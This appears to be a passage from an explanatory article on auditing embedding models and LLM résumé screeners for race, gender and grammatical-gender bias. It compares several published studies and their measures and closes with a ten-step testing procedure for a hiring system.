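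Matching names for frequency helps to show whether a model responds to race itself. Comparing names without matching them is closer to what applicants would experience, because a real system ranks an applicant called Latisha under her own name, however rare it is.

The résumés averaged 1,154 tokens, only a few of which were the name. When Wilson and Caliskan cut them down to a name and a job title, the number of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 17 to 23, and all the additional ones favoured women. They conclude that shorter résumés lead to more bias, but the results for race also became less one-sided, with Black names ahead in a third of the tests.

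### Is it the group or just the change?

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They changed the name on one résumé at a time, left the others unchanged, and counted how often someone in the top group dropped out. On average, changing the race or gender suggested by the name removed 45.75 per cent of candidates from the top five.

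Changing one White woman's name to another had a very similar effect, so these results don't show severe discrimination on their own. Typing errors and changes in spacing also pushed candidates out, though generally fewer than name changes did. With Mistral's model, however, replacing the line breaks in a résumé with spaces removed 72.76 per cent of candidates from the top five, far more than a new name did. The figures are high partly because the measure only follows candidates who start near the top. They have little room to rise, so any random disturbance will push some of them out.

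A difference in effect between the two directions of name change is better evidence of bias. In Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's removed 63.28 per cent of candidates from the top five, while changing women's names to men's removed 27.93 per cent. Random disturbance should affect both directions about equally, so this model seems to favour men's names. The favoured group varied between models. White men were most often the largest group among the top 10 per cent in Mistral's model, and White women were in Cohere's.

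Chat models that screen résumés don't follow one pattern either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men's names. It accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women, while Claude 3 Haiku accepted women 5.80 points more often than men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names as a control and found an effect that a test comparing only two groups would miss. Adding any name to a résumé lowered its score with some models and raised it with others.

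### Biographies without gender words

Even if an employer deletes the names, the rest of the text may reveal a person's gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this with nine embedding models, from GloVe and BERT to OpenAI's third-generation models. They used 24,000 artificial candidate profiles, each with a short biography and structured data on education, experience and languages. The biographies come in two versions, one without names, gendered pronouns or titles.

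A classifier trained to predict gender from the original profiles was right 96.9 to 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on the embedding. When the gender words were removed, it was still right 74.5 to 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the highest accuracy in both cases. The classifier also had the structured data, so measuring how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the biographies would require a run with those data alone.

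Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then trained a model to predict each candidate's suitability. They deliberately used training scores with a built-in gender bias, because an employer's past decisions may be biased too. The unfairness in this experiment therefore comes from the scores. The embedding lets the model identify which candidates are women, and an embedding without stereotypes could do that just as well.

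They also tried adversarial training, which is meant to remove information about gender during training. The network has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the suitability score and one for gender. Training minimises

total error = score error + λ × gender error

where λ sets the importance of the second term. The gender output learns to predict gender as well as it can. But on the way back to the shared layers, the program reverses the sign of the correction from the gender output, so these layers learn to make gender harder to predict.

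Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measured fairness in the model's top 100 candidates in two ways. First, they divided the number of people from the less common gender by the number from the other, so 20 women and 80 men give 0.25. Second, they used the dataset's unbiased scores to identify the 100 best candidates, then calculated separately what share of the men and of the women in that group the model had found. The table shows the range across the nine embeddings.

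| Biographies | Training | Gender ratio in top 100 | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.24–0.33 | 90–98% | 35–47% |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.35–0.70 | 86–96% | 49–69% |
| No gender words | Ordinary | 0.67–0.92 | 78–86% | 61–71% |
| No gender words | Adversarial | 0.64–0.89 | 84–92% | 63–75% |

Deleting the gender words helped more than adversarial training did. When the researchers combined the two, the gap between the share of the best men found and the share of the best women found shrank with five embeddings and grew with four. The choice of embedding mattered less than the deletion. Small differences between embeddings are unreliable, because finding one more or one fewer person changes a share by about 2 percentage points, and the researchers tested each final model only once.

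The fairer models generally found more of the best candidates overall. This is possible because the training scores were inaccurate for women, so a model that reproduced them more closely was worse at identifying the best candidates.

### Grammatical gender in five languages

In many languages, deleting names and pronouns isn't enough to hide a person's gender. In French, for example, an experienced consultant is a "consultant expérimenté" if male and a "consultante expérimentée" if female. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) at Malt, a platform for freelancers, tested how such endings affect search results in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They had language models write 4,019 profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, and 669 "twins" that differed from their originals only in gendered wording. They ranked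 each twin and its original against the same competitors, using 11 open embedding models and 200 project descriptions.

They used three measures:

- **Overlap in the top ten.** Of the cases in which at least one version reaches the top ten, this is the share in which both do.
- **Rank shift.** This is the average number of places between the two versions.
- **Direction.** The program ranks all the shifts by size, leaving out the cases with no shift. It then adds up the ranks of the shifts that favour the feminine version (W⁺) and of those that favour the masculine version (W⁻). The result, called the rank-biserial correlation, is (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻), which runs from -1 if every shift favours the masculine version to 1 if every shift favours the feminine one.

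The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Direction: English | Direction: French | Shift: English | Shift: French | Overlap: English | Overlap: French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | -0.99 | -0.99 | 0.41 | 525 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| BGE-M3 | -0.99 | -0.36 | 0.17 | 152 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.98 | -0.22 | 0.46 | 106 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Arctic Embed (m) | 0.01 | -0.03 | 0.00 | 162 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
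| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | -0.27 | -0.04 | 0.04 | 114 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

E5 has a direction of -0.99 in both languages, but the average shift is less than half a place in English and 525 places in French. In French, only a fifth of the profiles that reached the top ten in one version did so in both. Jouanneau and colleagues warn against reading the extreme English values as substantial bias. The direction would be -1 even if 995 of 1,000 comparisons showed no shift and the other five moved the masculine version up by one place, which hardly any recruiter would notice.

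The average shift can also be misleading, because most of the movement happens far below the places a recruiter would look at. Wording can matter even when the direction is near zero. Arctic Embed (m) moved French profiles by an average of 162 places without consistently favouring either gender, so an individual could lose a place in the top ten because of a word ending.

Spanish and German gave results similar to those in French, but Dutch rankings did not change. Jouanneau and colleagues think this is because Dutch marks gender so little that the twins were almost identical to the originals. English twins differed from the originals only in a few pronouns. The study did not vary names, so the stable English rankings don't contradict the experiments that did.

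### What each design measures

If only the name changes, any difference in the result comes from the name, but the test doesn't show which property of the name is responsible, since names also suggest age and class and differ in frequency. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses two versions of each CV, one that states the candidate's group at the top and one that only implies it through the name. If changing the group affects the score only in the second version, the cause may be something about the name other than the group it implies.

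A name is also a weaker signal than a whole résumé. When Seshadri and colleagues added suitable awards, clubs and volunteer work to the names, changing a candidate from White to Black removed a further 16.41 per cent of candidates from the top group, compared with 2.90 per cent for the reverse change.

An audit's results also depend on which résumés it ranks together. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that ranks each version of a résumé only against the same version of the other résumés. If a model lowered the cosine of every older woman's résumé by 0.05, the order of those résumés would stay the same, so rank-based measures would miss the penalty. Only a direct comparison of scores would reveal it. Most versions also change several things at once. The first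 turns a young man who lives nearby and speaks French into an older woman who lives far away and speaks French and English, so an effect could come from any of these changes.

| Study | What changes | Competitors | Measure of unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | First name | All versions of all résumés | Each group's share of the top 10% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | First name, sometimes activities | Unchanged | Share of top candidates who drop out |
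| Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys | Gender words deleted from all profiles | Other men and women | Gender ratio in the top 100; share of the best men and women found |
| Jouanneau and colleagues | Grammatical gender | Unchanged | Overlap, rank shift and direction |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Usually several traits | Same version of other résumés | Nine measures of scores, ranks and errors |

Artificial résumés can make a system look too sensitive or too fair. They tend to be similar, so many candidates have nearly the same score and a tiny change can move someone far in the ranking. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the gender removed 31.78 per cent of candidates on average with generated résumés, but 25.47 per cent with résumés from a public collection. Artificial texts can also hide bias because they lack much of the variety of real ones. The profiles in Malt's experiment had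 a vocabulary of 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in a sample of the same size from the platform. Real résumés also contain indirect signals, such as career breaks, which a test that only changes names or word endings leaves out.

### A procedure for one application

Suppose a company uses an embedding model to rank applicants, and its recruiters read only the first 20 résumés. A developer could test the system as follows.

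1. **Collect realistic documents.** Use real vacancies and past applications where the law allows it, with names removed. Ask people who know the jobs to mark which applicants are qualified. Yashwant and colleagues recommend including unqualified applicants as well, because a system can also discriminate by promoting them.
2. **Prepare the names.** Choose several dozen for each group, match them as far as possible for frequency and typical decade of birth, and leave out names that are also common words. Run a second set with the names that applicants actually have. To test age, compare names of the same sex and ethnicity from different decades. Changing graduation dates is harder to interpret, because it also changes how much experience a person seems to have.
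3. **Add controls.** Include a version without a name, a version with another name from the same group, and a version with different line breaks.
4. **Run the whole system.** Replace one résumé at a time and keep the other applicants unchanged. Don't test the embedding model alone, because another part of the system may remove the name first or add a bias of its own.
5. **Record three results for each change.** These are the change in score, the change in rank, and whether the applicant moved into or out of the first 20. Keep changes from group A to group B separate from changes in the other direction.
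6. **Compare with the controls.** If a change of group removes 30 per cent of applicants from the first 20 and a change within the group removes 29 per cent, the system is mainly unstable. If one direction removes 40 per cent and the other 20, it probably favours a group.
7. **Test the names, not the documents.** Average the results for each name, then shuffle the names between the groups to get a p-value. Correct for the number of comparisons.
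8. **Calculate the selection rates.** Under the American four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The callback rates in Boston and Chicago, 6.45 and 9.65 per cent, have a ratio of 0.67 and would fail. A ratio above 0.8 can still hide a consistent disadvantage.
9. **Check real applicants too.** Among those marked as qualified, compare how many women and men, or older and younger people, reach the first 20. This can reveal indirect signals that changing names would miss, but it requires information about the applicants' groups, which the company must collect lawfully.
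10. **Try a remedy and repeat the test.** Removing names and gendered words is a reasonable first attempt. Check that the system still finds qualified applicants, and run the test again whenever the embedding model or another part of the system changes.
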